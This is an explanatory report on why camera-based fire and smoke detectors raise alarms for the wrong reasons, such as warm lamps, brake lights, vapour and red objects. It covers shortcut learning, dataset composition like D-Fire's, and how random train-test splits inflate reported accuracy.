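# Spurious cues in camera-based fire and smoke detection: how industrial detectors trigger on the wrong thing, and how this is found and corrected

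## How does a camera system decide there is a fire, and what would be a wrong reason?

Video fire detection is the automatic recognition of flames and smoke in camera images. Warehouses, tunnels, power stations and other industrial sites use it alongside ordinary smoke and heat detectors. Designing Buildings' *Developing test methods to assess video flame and video smoke detectors*, a 2019 article by the building-research charity BRE Trust, says it emerged around 2004. The central part of a present-day system is the detector, a vision model trained on example images. It marks fire or smoke in each frame and gives each mark a confidence score. The alarm system consists of the detector and whatever turns its scores into an alarm, including a threshold, filters and sometimes other sensors or a person at a screen.

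A model trained on examples can come to depend on something that merely accompanied fire in its training images, such as warm lamplight or a night scene. Its alarms then have little to do with whether anything is burning. Understanding why this is hard to notice requires knowing what the system computes and how people count its errors.

### Why sites add cameras

A point detector is a small sensor, usually on the ceiling, that responds when smoke or heat reaches it, which takes longer under a high roof. *Image-Based Fire Detection in Industrial Environments with YOLOv4* (Zell, Pålsson and colleagues, 2023) gives a general ceiling limit of 10.5 metres for point smoke detectors and for aspirating systems, which draw air through pipes to a sensor. Optical beam detectors, which send light across a hall and respond when smoke dims it, reach 25 metres, or 40 in an extra-sensitive mode. Heat detectors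 do worse under high roofs because the plume cools as it rises. Honeywell, which sells detection equipment, explains in *Challenges for Fire Detection in Large Open Spaces Part 1* that the fire is large by the time the ceiling is hot enough to trigger them. Outdoor plant has no ceiling to collect the smoke.

The height limits are less firm than they seem. BRE's *Smoke Detection in High Ceiling Spaces* gives 15 metres for aspirating systems instead of 10.5, says the scientific basis of the limits is unknown, and reports that both aspirating and beam detectors picked up smoke under much higher ceilings. Speed and coverage are therefore stronger reasons to use cameras than any inability of the older detectors to work under high ceilings.

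There is some direct evidence that cameras can detect fires sooner than ceiling alarms, though it comes from only one video. Zell and colleagues ran their detector on footage of two fires that someone had deliberately started in a warehouse. It marked the first fire 12 seconds before the ceiling alarm sounded and the second 23 seconds before. An older and larger comparison also favoured video for smouldering fires. *An Initial Evaluation of Video-based Fire Detection Technologies* (Gottuk, Harrison and colleagues, 2004), a study for the US Naval Research Laboratory, compared two commercial video systems with four sets of point smoke detectors in a mock ship's compartment three metres high. The video systems detected 20 and 19 of 20 smouldering fires, while the point systems detected between 4 and 16. In some tests the smoke stayed in a layer below the ceiling, where the cameras could see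 it.

The order reversed for flaming fires, with the video systems detecting 9 and 8 of 13 and the point systems between 9 and 13, mostly because small pans of heptane burn with little visible smoke. Cameras also need a line of sight, which a stack of pallets can block, and they respond to light. One of the two video systems raised alarms when sunlight came in through an open door, when someone switched the lamps on and off, and when people worked on ladders. None of the point detectors did so in those tests.

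### From one frame to an alarm

When a camera over a loading bay captures a frame, the system scales it to the detector's input size. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) tested two small public detectors at an input size of 640 pixels. Both belong to the YOLO family of neural networks, which find objects in an image fast enough for live video. The detector returns a list of rectangles, called boxes, each with a class (fire or smoke) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score is not a probability, so a score of 0.6 does not mean that six in ten such boxes contain fire, and 0.6 from one model need not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

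Suppose the detector marks three boxes in the frame: fire at 0.35 on a forklift's beacon, smoke at 0.30 by the dock door, and smoke at 0.20 under the roof. An alarm is a single yes or no, so the system must reduce these numbers to one score for the image. The standard rule takes the highest, 0.35, and the system raises an alarm if that score is at least the threshold *t*. Here that means an alarm with *t* at 0.25 but not at 0.5. Another rule, "noisy-OR", combines the scores so that several weak boxes can produce a high one. It gives 1 − (0.65 × 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.64, which would raise the alarm at either threshold.

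Two rates describe how such a system performs on a set of test images:

- detection rate = (images with fire or smoke that score *t* or more) ÷ (all images with fire or smoke)
- false alarm rate = (images without fire or smoke that score *t* or more) ÷ (all images without fire or smoke)

Sandireddy measured missed fires and false alarms on the test part of D-Fire, a public collection of fire and smoke pictures. Of the 4,306 test images, 2,005 show neither fire nor smoke, according to *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026). With the highest-box rule and a threshold of 0.5, the detector YOLOv8n caught 82.7% of the images with fire or smoke, missing about 400, and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the others, or 14 images. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 cut the misses to about 100 but raised the number of false alarms to about 48.

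Most publications instead report a score for boxes. A predicted box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with a hand-drawn box is at least half of the area the two cover together. Mean average precision (mAP) summarizes how well a detector does by this standard over all thresholds. Sandireddy's two detectors reached an mAP of only 0.746 and 0.771, but when one image with fire or smoke and one without were picked at random, they gave the first a higher score more than 99% of the time. A misplaced box, or a missed second flame beside a detected one, lowers the mAP but does not affect whether an alarm is raised.

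The box score (mAP) can also make a detector look better than it is. The two detectors had nearly equal mAP, but at the same threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the fire and smoke images and the other missed 8.4%. A buyer comparing only mAP would not see this difference.

Counting by image also has weaknesses. One of the models of Zell and colleagues had a precision (the share of its detections that were right) of 75% when counted by box and 99.3% for fire when counted by image. But only 31 of the test images showed no fire, and the model raised a false alarm on one of them, so we can learn almost nothing from the 99.3% about how often it would raise false alarms when there is no fire. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted by image or by video clip. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* counted any detection as an alarm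 and found, before any filtering, false alarms on 19.4% of the harmless D-Fire images and on 52% of 25 harmless video clips. The clips are different footage, so the comparison is loose, but a clip has many frames, and a single box that scores too high in any of them is enough for a false alarm. A camera on a working site runs all day, every day, which gives the detector many more frames in which to make that mistake.

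### From colour rules to trained networks

Early systems had no training images to go wrong with. Engineers wrote down what a flame pixel looks like. Chen, Wu and Chiou (2004), in *An early fire-detection method based on image processing*, picked out fire pixels mainly by the strength and saturation of their red component, and a patent claim with nearly the same title, *Early fire detection method and system based on image processing*, spells out such a rule. With R, G and B as the red, green and blue values of a pixel, each from 0 to 255, and S as its saturation, a pixel counts as flame if

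- R > R_T
- R ≥ G > B
- S ≥ (255 − R) × S_T ÷ R_T

R_T is a threshold for red, and the claim defines S_T as the pixel's saturation when its red value equals R_T. The last condition requires less saturation as the red value rises, and none when it reaches 255.

*Image Processing Based Forest Fire Detection* (2012) gives the average colour of one flame region as 252.5, 210.3 and 83.1, which passes the rule easily if R_T is set at, say, 180. Another flame region averages 174.4, 121.1 and 89.4 and fails. An engineer could lower R_T to 150 to include it. But a cream wall under a warm bulb, with values of perhaps 250, 215 and 160, passes at both thresholds, so the rule cannot distinguish it from fire.

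Colour alone produces false positives, so researchers added other conditions. *BoWFire* (2015) added texture. *Real-time Fire and Flame Detection in Video* (Töreyin, Dedeoğlu and colleagues, 2006) required fire-coloured pixels to move, flicker (turbulent flames do so around 10 times a second) and vary in brightness across the region. It gives the example of a child in a fire-coloured T-shirt, which a detector using only colour and motion cannot reject. *Attention-Based Spatio-Temporal Approach for Fire and Smoke Detection* (Mirrashid, Khoshbin and colleagues, 2023) gives the industrial equivalent, a moving orange box.

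Convolutional neural networks then replaced most of these rules, and YOLO detectors are now the usual choice. The network receives labelled images and adjusts its internal weights until its output matches the labels, without being given a description of a flame. This removed much tedious tuning and made detectors far better at recognising fire in its many shapes, but it also made false alarms harder to trace. When a lamp set off a colour rule, an engineer could see which condition had let it through, whereas a trained network has no list of conditions to check. Mirrashid and colleagues count the lack of control over the detection process among the main drawbacks of such networks, and report that detectors working on single images confuse the sun and street lights with fire.

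### Right and wrong reasons

A detector's "reasons" here are the image features whose removal would lower its score, not reasons in the human sense.

A *spurious cue* is a feature that appeared with fire in the training images but is not evidence of fire where the detector is used. Models acquire such cues through a process called shortcut learning. For example, a detector may score a wall lamp as fire because of its warmth or brightness, even though a person can easily see that it is a lamp. A *look-alike* is something that resembles fire or smoke so closely that the image alone may not settle what it is. In a still picture, even a careful observer may be unable to tell a bank of mist from smoke. A *wrong-reason alarm* is an alarm produced by a spurious cue, whether or not there is a fire.

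Crossing the state of the site with the reason for the alarm gives four cases.

| Case | Industrial example | How an alarm count records it |
|---|---|---|
| Fire, right reason | Flames rise behind boxes in a warehouse and the detector marks them, as in the video of Zell and colleagues | Correct detection |
| Fire, wrong reason | A fire burns in the hall, but the only box above the threshold lies on a spotlight | Correct detection |
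| No fire, right reason | Someone uses an aerosol spray and the haze resembles smoke; both video systems of Gottuk and colleagues raised alarms at this | False alarm |
| No fire, wrong reason | Street lights shine over a yard at night; Sandireddy found them among the harmless scenes with the highest scores | False alarm |

The entry for the street lights is partly a guess. A high score on a lamp does not show which of the lamp's features produced it, and experiments are needed to find out.

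People notice false alarms because someone goes to check and finds a lamp. An alarm raised for the wrong reason during a real fire is more worrying, because it is counted as a success. The warehouse video comes close to showing this. While real fires burned, the detector also marked water falling from the ceiling as smoke and very bright lights as fire. Zell and colleagues rightly list these as sources of false alarms, but they could also trigger an alarm when there is a fire. Suppose the flames are still hidden in a frame and only the box around a spotlight clears the threshold. The image contains a fire and the system raised an alarm, so the detection rate goes up. In a hall without spotlights, the system would not raise an alarm for the same fire.

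A stricter count that checks each box would catch the error in that frame, because the box on the spotlight does not overlap the fire. It would miss the error when the cue and the fire are in the same place. If a model gives high scores to bright orange patches in dark surroundings, its boxes at night will fall on the flames and both counts will be perfect. The model's reliance on this cue shows up only when a fire breaks out in daylight, or when someone installs an orange lamp in a dark yard.

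The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) describes how an attribute can occur with more than one class. Warm light, for example, appears in images with fire and in images without it. A model that uses warm light to predict fire will be wrong on the images that have warm light but no fire. Even a large test set will not reveal these errors if it contains no such images.

Label errors can distort the count in the other direction. One of the worst "misses" in Sandireddy's test was a large white plume from a power plant's cooling towers, which someone had labelled as smoke. The detector drew no box on it, which was arguably correct, but the plume was counted as a missed fire.

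### The glow on the wall

Suppose a fire starts behind a row of cabinets, where the camera cannot see it, but casts an orange glow on the opposite wall. If the detector raises an alarm because of the glow, is it doing so for the wrong reason?

It would be odd to call reflected firelight a wrong reason for an alarm, because a fire out of view does light up its surroundings. Engineers have tried to use this light for detection. Owrutsky, Nelson and colleagues (2003), in *Spectral-Based Component of the Volume Sensor Program*, filmed small fires in a laboratory fume hood with a camcorder in night mode, behind a filter that blocked most visible light. In a paper fire, the filtered image clearly showed light reflected from the surface behind the flame, which the ordinary image did not show. A later patent application by Owrutsky and Steinhurst uses the same idea, that light scattered from common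 building materials can reveal a fire the camera cannot see directly.

If a warm lamp replaced the fire behind the same cabinets, the wall might look identical in a single frame, pixel for pixel, and the same detector would then give it the same score. Owrutsky and colleagues noticed one difference: reflections of a fire flicker in step at several places. A detector that examines one frame at a time cannot detect this flicker.

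So the same feature is evidence in one case and worthless in the other, and the dictionary sense of "spurious" does not help tell the cases apart. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a correlation may still be stable and useful. For example, tides and the brightness of the night are correlated because both depend on the moon. Causation does not settle whether a glow is good evidence of fire either, because fire and lamps both cause a glow.

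How useful the glow is as evidence of fire depends on how often it appears at that site without one. As an invented example, suppose that in an unlit cable tunnel a glow appears in half of all hidden fires and in one in 10,000 fire-free frames. A glow is then 5,000 times as common with a fire as without one, and a detector that ignored it would lose its best evidence. Now suppose that warm lamps light the wall of a hall half the time, whether or not there is a fire, and that any hidden fire would be too far from the wall to add its own glow. A glow there is equally common with and without a fire, so it carries no information.

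The same dependence on place appears in a short proof from another field. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) is about programs that choose which algorithm to run on a problem, but the argument is general. Let *h* be the model's output and *y* the truth, with 1 for fire and 0 for none. Let *h̄* be the output averaged over all values of the suspect feature while the genuine evidence stays fixed. Then, with E for the average over the data the model meets in use,

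E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term measures how much the output varies with the suspect feature. If it is above zero, the model relies on that feature, and this reliance increases its error by exactly the value of the term. The equation holds only if the suspect feature adds no information about *y* where the detector is used, once the genuine evidence is known. The lamplit hall meets this condition but the tunnel does not, so the proof does not justify removing the glow in the tunnel.

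The result needs a small correction for alarms because it concerns the score, and an alarm depends only on whether the score reaches the threshold. If the threshold is above 0.20, a lamp that raises the score from 0.05 to 0.20 adds error under the equation but triggers no alarm. The same lamp triggers a false alarm if the site lowers its threshold to 0.15.

Whether a cue is spurious depends on where the detector is used. This is true of the cooling-tower plume as well as the glow. White vapour over a dry timber yard is a good reason to send someone to look, but over a power station it is there every working day. Moving a detector from one site to the other can make a reliable cue spurious without any change to the model, and so can fitting new lamps in the hall where it is already installed.

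## Why do detectors learn lighting, colour or setting instead of fire?

A detector picks up a spurious cue because the cue helps it match the labels on its training images. During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's score for an image is from the label a person gave it, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. If most of the fire images are orange and most of the others are not, weights that respond to orange lower the loss, so training strengthens them. It also strengthens weights that respond to the shape of a flame. Each feature's influence depends on how well it separates the labelled images and how easily the network can compute it.

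### The glow and the flame

An invented example shows how the feature that separates the images better can take over. A training set has 1,000 images with fire and 1,000 without. An orange glow appears in 95% of the fire images and 5% of the others. A flame shape appears in 90% and 10%, because some flames are too small to have a clear outline and some harmless things, such as a flapping tarpaulin, have an outline much like a flame's. Within each class the two features are independent, so a fire image with a glow is no more likely to show a flame shape than a fire image without one. Multiplying the percentages gives these numbers of images:

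| What the image shows | Images with fire | Images without fire | Probability of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow and flame shape | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Glow only | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Flame shape only | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Neither | 5 | 855 | 0.6% |

The last column is the share of fire images in each row. With the usual loss, a model that used these two features as well as possible would give exactly these scores. A glow multiplies the odds of fire by 95/5 = 19, and its absence divides them by 19. The factor for the flame shape is 90/10 = 9. A lamp's glow with no flame therefore has odds of 19/9, or a probability of 68%, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 raises an alarm. A flame without a glow has odds of 9/19, or 32%, and the system misses it. The flame shape changes the score but never the decision, because its factor is smaller than the glow's.

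Going by the glow is the best the model can do on the training images. The glow and the flame shape disagree in 280 of them, and going by the glow gets 190 of those right, while going by the flame shape would get only 90. On test images with the same percentages, the model is right 95% of the time. A model that used only the flame shape would be right 90% of the time, so a developer comparing the two would discard the flame-shape model.

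Suppose someone installs the model with the better test result in a hall where lamps cast a glow in 40% of the fire-free frames. Its false alarm rate there is 40%, compared with 5% in the test. The discarded model would have stayed at 10%, provided that flame-like shapes are no more common in the hall than in the training images. Raising the threshold to 0.7 lowers the installed model's false alarm rate to 4%, because only images with both features then raise an alarm. But if fires look as they did in training, the share of missed fires rises from 5% to 14.5%.

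Features in real images are not independent. A visible flame, for example, produces a glow. The more often flame and glow appear together, the fewer images show one without the other, and the network can learn which one to rely on only from those images.

### Why colour comes first

In the example, the network learned the glow because that cue separated the images better, but networks also tend to rely on colour when it has no such advantage. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) used simple artificial images in which colour, scale, shape and orientation were equally useful for telling the classes apart. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the networks relied most on colour, followed by scale, shape and orientation, regardless of their architecture or training algorithm. The proposed explanation is that colour is simpler to compute. The 2021 paper estimates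 the complexity of the colour cue at about 1,200 parameters, shape at 17,600 and orientation at more than 273,000.

Networks also tend to learn colour early in training. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) used handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 in one class and 5 to 9 in the other. In one class 90% of the digits were red, and in the other 90% were green. Colour accounted for much of the variation among the images, and the network readily learned the features that varied most. An orange glow that fills a third of the frame would likewise be learned before a small flame. Once the network uses the glow, it classifies 1,900 of the 2,000 images in the example above correctly, so few images remain that push it towards learning anything else.

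An older experiment, *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019), found the same bias towards the low-level cue and suggested that the network reaches that solution in fewer rounds of training. When the experimenters introduced false patterns into the low-level cue, the network began to use the high-level cue as well. Rebalancing a dataset is based on the same idea.

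These experiments used toy images. The texture of a flame may be easier to learn than the shape of a digit, so colour's advantage could be smaller in fire images. I still expect colour to be easier to learn, because a detector can recognise a patch of orange from the colour of its pixels alone, but to recognise a flame it must also learn how the pixels are arranged.

### From Clever Hans to large pretrained models

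Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same effect in an image classifier, which recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). According to *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues' general account of shortcut learning in 2020 traced shortcuts to both the data and the learning process. Testing a model on images that differ from its training data can show whether it has learned the intended features.

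Large models trained on broad data can also learn spurious cues. Many present-day vision systems start from a large network already trained on millions of general images, and this wider range of images ought to break up accidental correlations. But Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, conclude from earlier studies that neither scale nor self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without human labels, solves the problem in itself. Their main example is pathology, where large pretrained models encoded which scanner or laboratory had produced a slide, which reduced diagnostic accuracy. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large models that answer questions about pictures on 124 spurious patterns, and found that even the best of them often relied on such patterns. Newer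 models may do better, but their size alone is no reason to assume so.

Some of the cues are hard for a person to see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) recompressed the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so that each kind of object tended to have its own JPEG settings. They trained a network on each of several versions, in which this link was weaker or stronger. Weak links did no noticeable harm, but with strong ones the network recognised fewer objects in the original test images. Accuracy went up on test images recompressed in the same way as the training images. A test set that contains the same shortcut can therefore make a worse model look better.

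Camera settings can also be spurious cues. Stojnić and colleagues found that, in a collection of captioned internet pictures, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. Camera settings interfered more with networks trained on a selection in which topic and settings were more strongly linked. These experiments did not involve fire, but fire data could contain the same kind of cue, because a fire photographed at night and a warehouse photographed by day differ in exposure as well as colour.

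### What fire datasets contain

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that the sampling of a dataset introduces. In its example of telling land birds from water birds, the background correlates with the label in nature because water birds live near water. A signature that appears mostly on pictures of one class correlates with the label only because of how someone assembled the pictures. The glow of a fire at night is a correlation that exists in the world, so collecting more photographs of night fires will not remove it. Other correlations in fire data come mainly from how the dataset was assembled.

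*Fire and Smoke Datasets in 20 Years* (Haeri Boroujeni, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) lists 29 public datasets, 12 of which consist entirely of material from other datasets or the internet. DeepFire's images came from searches for keywords such as "mountain fire", "forest fire", "forest" and "mountain". FF-Det's pictures were cropped to focus on the fire, and people and firefighting equipment were edited out. The FIRE dataset has 755 pictures of fire or heavy smoke and 244 of nature scenes, mostly trees, lakes, waterfalls and foggy forest. A model could do well on FIRE by treating green and blue as signs that there is no fire. Pictures of lakes and waterfalls also would not teach it to tell a lamp from a fire.

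Some collections avoid this gap by including hard negatives, which are fire-free images that contain something likely to be mistaken for fire. BoWFire includes sunsets and red and yellow objects. MIVIA's *Large Fire Dataset with Negative Samples*, which has 36,554 images, deliberately adds headlights, reflections, glare, fog, dust and red clothing.

Images of industrial interiors are scarcer. O'Hara (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Industrial Fire Detection*, explains that curated images of early indoor fires are rare because staging such fires is dangerous, costly and difficult. This doesn't explain a shortage of industrial scenes without fire, which a factory camera records all day. If a dataset has few pictures of lit halls, its makers could add more at far lower cost than adding another fire.

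Artificial fires are one response to the shortage, but they can introduce other spurious cues. *Enhancing wildfire detection* describes earlier work that combined real or simulated smoke with forest backgrounds. If only the smoke images have been edited, a detector could identify them by a hard edge around the plume or a mismatch in compression, without recognising smoke. The results of Stojnić and colleagues make this a reasonable worry, but they do not show that any smoke detector has learned such a cue.

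O'Hara avoided part of the problem by rendering a warehouse in a game engine both with and without fire, so the renderer's look appears in every class. A small classifier reached 96% accuracy on the rendered test images, and a YOLO detector marked the flames in all 10 real photographs. A detector that misses a quarter of all fires would pass such a trial about once in 18 attempts. Every photograph showed fire, so the trial could not reveal false alarms.

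Other faults are plausible but lack direct evidence:

- People may photograph fires more often at dusk or at night, when flames stand out, which would tie fire to dark surroundings.
- One camera may have filmed most of the staged fires, so that its time stamp or lens marks predict fire. Delzer and Bender describe a close parallel in medicine, where a model for detecting pneumonia used hospital-specific markers on X-rays because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.
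- Vapour that someone has labelled as smoke may occur in training images too. The cooling-tower plume that Sandireddy found was in D-Fire's test part, so it could not teach a detector anything. The same labelling decision in the training part would teach it that white vapour is smoke.

Labels may also miss real smoke. Several of Sandireddy's false alarms came from hillside cameras, where the detector marked a small spot near the horizon. He could not tell whether some of these spots were distant smoke that nobody had labelled.

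### D-Fire and its negatives

D-Fire deserves a closer look because so many of the detectors in this field train on it. Gaia, the group behind it, gives the composition of its 21,527 images as follows:

| Category | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fire only | 1,164 | 5% |
| Smoke only | 5,867 | 27% |
| Fire and smoke | 4,658 | 22% |
| Neither | 9,838 | 46% |

D-Fire has plenty of negative images, which, according to Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues, show things that could be mistaken for fire or smoke. The dataset as a whole comes from legal fire simulations in a technology park in Belo Horizonte, surveillance cameras overlooking landscapes at a university and a state park, and the internet. The surveillance footage includes rain and insects on the lens. The D-Fire negatives that scored highest in Sandireddy's test included a forest in fog, clouds over mountains, decorative lights and a warm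 lamp on a bedroom wall.

It is less clear how far D-Fire covers industry. Its known camera locations are outdoors, so any images of lit factory halls would have to come mostly from the internet portion. The 9,838 negatives form a single category, so the published counts don't show how many contain a loading bay at night, a furnace or a steam vent. Even with those counts, the risk of a model learning the wrong cue would depend on how much more common the cue is with fire than without it, and on how that difference compares with the one at the site. In the glow-and-flame example, 5% of the negatives contained a glow. At the same rate, D-Fire would have about 490 negatives with a glow, and a model could still learn to rely on the glow if 95% of the fire images had one.

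In the published counts, 80% of the 5,822 images with flames also show smoke, compared with 37% of the images without flames. A network could therefore use smoke to help recognise flames. Sandireddy's results are compatible with this. At a threshold set to miss 5% of positive images overall, YOLOv8n caught 99.6% of the images with both flames and smoke and 95.4% of those with flames only. But images with both also contain two things to detect, which could explain the difference even if the network does not use smoke to recognise flames. Smoke is also real evidence of fire, so relying on it would do harm mainly where a fire produces flames but little visible smoke.

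Malladi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Revolutionizing Wildfire Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* that D-Fire also contains synthetic images. Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues list none among D-Fire's sources, so this remains unconfirmed.

### Splitting by frame or by camera

Developers usually set aside some of their images for testing, often at random. This is reasonable for unrelated photographs but not for video, because neighbouring frames are almost identical. *High Quality Fire Smoke Dataset* (2024) has 12,166 images from just over 250 video clips, or just under 50 per clip on average. Even if a clip contributed only ten frames and a random fifth of all frames went into the test set, the chance that a given test frame had none of the clip's other nine frames in the training set would be 0.2 to the ninth power, about one in two million. Practically every test frame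 therefore has a close match in the training set, and a network can score well by recognising the yard, the parked lorry or the position of the lamp instead of the fire.

*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found such overlap within and between general image datasets. It also found that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones. The evidence for D-Fire is thinner. Sandireddy noticed that two of the missed test images were near-duplicates of each other, so the dataset contains such pairs, but this does not show that any pair is split between the training and test sets.

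Even without duplicates, a random split gives the test set the same correlations as the training set. If 95% of the fires glow in the training set, about 95% glow in the test set, and the model from the example keeps its 95% accuracy. Delzer and Bender make the same point about validation images, which developers use to choose between models. If those images share the correlation, the choice favours whichever model exploits the shortcut best.

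Malladi and colleagues report 97.5% accuracy on D-Fire's test images. Their false-alarm figures are inconsistent, with 186 in one place and a rate that implies about 80 in another. Even a consistent figure would describe only images from the same collection, so a site owner could not use it to predict how the model would perform on an unfamiliar camera.

Splitting by camera means putting all frames from one camera in either the training set or the test set. A held-out camera shows a scene that is absent from training, so the detector gets no help from memorised backgrounds, lens marks or recorder compression. This matters less for internet photographs, because most come from different cameras and a random split is already close to a split by camera, except where several pictures show the same fire. For surveillance video the difference can be large. *Obscured Wildfire Flame Detection by Spatio-temporal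 Analysis of Smoke Patterns* (2026) cut footage from seven drones over one prescribed burn in Arizona into about 840 clips of 20 frames each. Holding out all of one drone's footage would give a harder test than holding out clips, but the test footage would still show the same forest and the same burn.

Testing on a different dataset changes the cameras, places and labelling practice all at once. In a review, Haeri Boroujeni and colleagues trained a standard classifier on each of 11 fire datasets and tested each model on all 11. Every model scored above 92% on its own dataset, but accuracy was below 75% in more than three quarters of the 110 pairings with another dataset. The model trained on D-Fire scored 98% on its own data and less than 60% on five of the ten other datasets. The individual figures should be treated with caution because the review's table and text disagree in places. Some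 accuracies are also far below what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question, which suggests mismatched labels or unbalanced test sets. The drop is too widespread to dismiss, but these results don't show which cue caused it.

A split by camera does not expose a cue that all the cameras share. If every camera in a dataset filmed its staged fires after dark and its fire-free scenes by day, a held-out camera would have the same pattern, and the glow rule would pass again. To expose it, the developer needs held-out cameras with lamps in their fire-free footage, ideally from the kind of site where the detector will work. Such cameras rarely record a real fire, so their footage is good for measuring false alarms but hardly measures missed fires. With only a few cameras, the result also depends heavily on which one the developer holds out. Holding out each in turn and reporting every result at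 least shows that variation.

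## Which lights, colours and vapours trigger detectors in practice?

Fire cameras are repeatedly reported to give false alarms for lamps, vehicle lights, low sun, red objects, steam, fog, shadows and, with thermal cameras, hot equipment. Most of these reports record what the detector marked but not what raised the detection score. For a lamp, the cause could be its brightness, its colour or the dark wall behind it.

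When nobody has tested why a detector triggered, it helps to ask whether a careful viewer would make the same mistake from the same picture. If so, the trigger is a look-alike. If the viewer would see at once that the object is a lamp, the picture contains information the detector didn't use, and a spurious cue is likely. However, the system may have shrunk the frame until the lamp was only a few pixels wide, and a viewer might not recognise it at that size either.

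### Lamps, brake lights and low sun

In a colour image, a flame is usually brighter than its surroundings and somewhere between red and yellow, as are many lamps. Overexposure makes the two even more alike. A pixel's red, green and blue values stop at 255, so a source bright enough to reach that limit in all three appears white and loses its texture. The brightest part of a flame and a bare bulb can both appear as a white patch with an orange rim. Lamp reflections on a wet floor or a steel door are even harder to distinguish from flames because they have the lamp's colour but not its outline.

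The 2026 Hindustan Times article *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?* describes how Kristi Buckley of Houston got an alert at work from her Wyze home security camera that the neighbour's house was on fire. The video showed the red brake lights of the neighbour's car in the dark. She told the reporter that the false fire alert keeps recurring.

Buckley saw the mistake when she played the video, so the brake lights did not look like fire to a person, at least in moving pictures. The most likely spurious cue is red light in darkness, but the report mentions no trial with the same car by day or with white lights. The camera also looks out through a living-room window, where a reflection has set off a tornado warning, so a reflection is another possible cause. The case is weak evidence about how often an industrial detector would make this error, because the Wyze system writes a description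 of the scene, whereas an industrial detector draws boxes with scores.

Industrial evidence about lamps is older. The 2004 Navy tests come closest to isolating a cause, because one of the two video systems raised alarms when someone switched the lamps on and off. Switching a lamp changes little else in a room, so the change in light very probably triggered the alarms. The bright lights in Zell and colleagues' warehouse video are harder to interpret because real fires were burning at the same time.

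Flame-like triggers may be more common than smoke-like ones. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* reports false alarm rates, before any filtering, of 69% for fire and 22% for smoke on harmless video clips from the public FIRESENSE collection. There were only 25 of these clips, and the rates are consistent with false alarms on 11 of 16 clips for fire and 2 of 9 for smoke, so a few different clips could change the comparison.

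### Red and orange objects, and the Idaho studies

The colour of a red jacket or an orange crate can satisfy the early colour rules for flame pixels. With a trained network, the role of colour has to be inferred. *Detecting Fire with Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Environments* (Griffel, Al Rashdan and Boza, 2021) cites a 2018 network that was more than 90% accurate but gave more false positives on images dominated by red objects or fire-like sunlight. This suggests that the network relied on colour, although those images may also be harder in other ways.

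Griffel and his co-authors worked at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that has produced two of the few studies aimed at industrial scenes. American nuclear plants post a worker, known as a fire watch, wherever welding or similar work is under way or fire protection is out of service. The laboratory wanted a camera to do this job. Both studies are several years old, and neither was designed to identify what triggers false alarms.

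The first, from *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring* (Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell, 2019), combined a colour rule with a network that processes sequences of frames. The rule selected regions with at least 300 flame-coloured pixels, and the network processed crops of these regions in sequences of ten frames, one per second. The test used 62 videos of industrial scenes, half with fire and half without, from a different source than the training data. The system detected every fire and raised false alarms on 8% of the videos without fire.

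These are good results, but the test was small. With no misses in 31 videos, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 9%. The 8% false-alarm rate doesn't match a whole number of videos out of 31, since two would be 6.5% and three would be 9.7%. Some harmless videos may have been left out of the count because they had too few flame-coloured frames to reach the network. For example, two false alarms in 25 videos would give 8%.

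The system missed 5% of the ten-second windows with fire and raised false alarms on 15% of those without. Both error rates were lower per video because a video counted as fire only if most of its windows did. This majority vote doesn't carry over directly to a working site, where the camera records continuously and a fire that has just started fills only a few windows.

Al Rashdan and colleagues point out that a network could learn to recognise firefighters instead of flames if firefighters appeared only in scenes with fire. To check for such cues, they compared the labels on the two classes of training videos and found that many labels occurred in both. This overlap makes it less likely that the network relies on a cue such as a fire engine, but comparing labels can't reveal a cue that nobody labelled, such as warm light.

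In the second study, Griffel and colleagues trained a network on single images. They collected 12,372 images, half of them with fire, and set aside a random fifth for testing. On these 2,474 images, the network marked 45 harmless scenes as fire (about 3.6% of the harmless images) and missed 69 fires (about 5.6% of the fire images). The researchers did not sort the errors by cause and recommended further testing.

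Even these totals are doubtful because the images were split at random. Some of them came from FiSmo, a collection of emergency scenes, and the 2019 study found that many FiSmo videos show the same pipework from similar angles. If the images repeat scenes in the same way, a random split would put near-copies in both the training and the test set.

The errors in both studies therefore count only as false alarms of unknown cause. Lamps still trigger newer detectors. One of the worst false alarms that Sandireddy found in 2026 came from a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

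### Night cameras without colour

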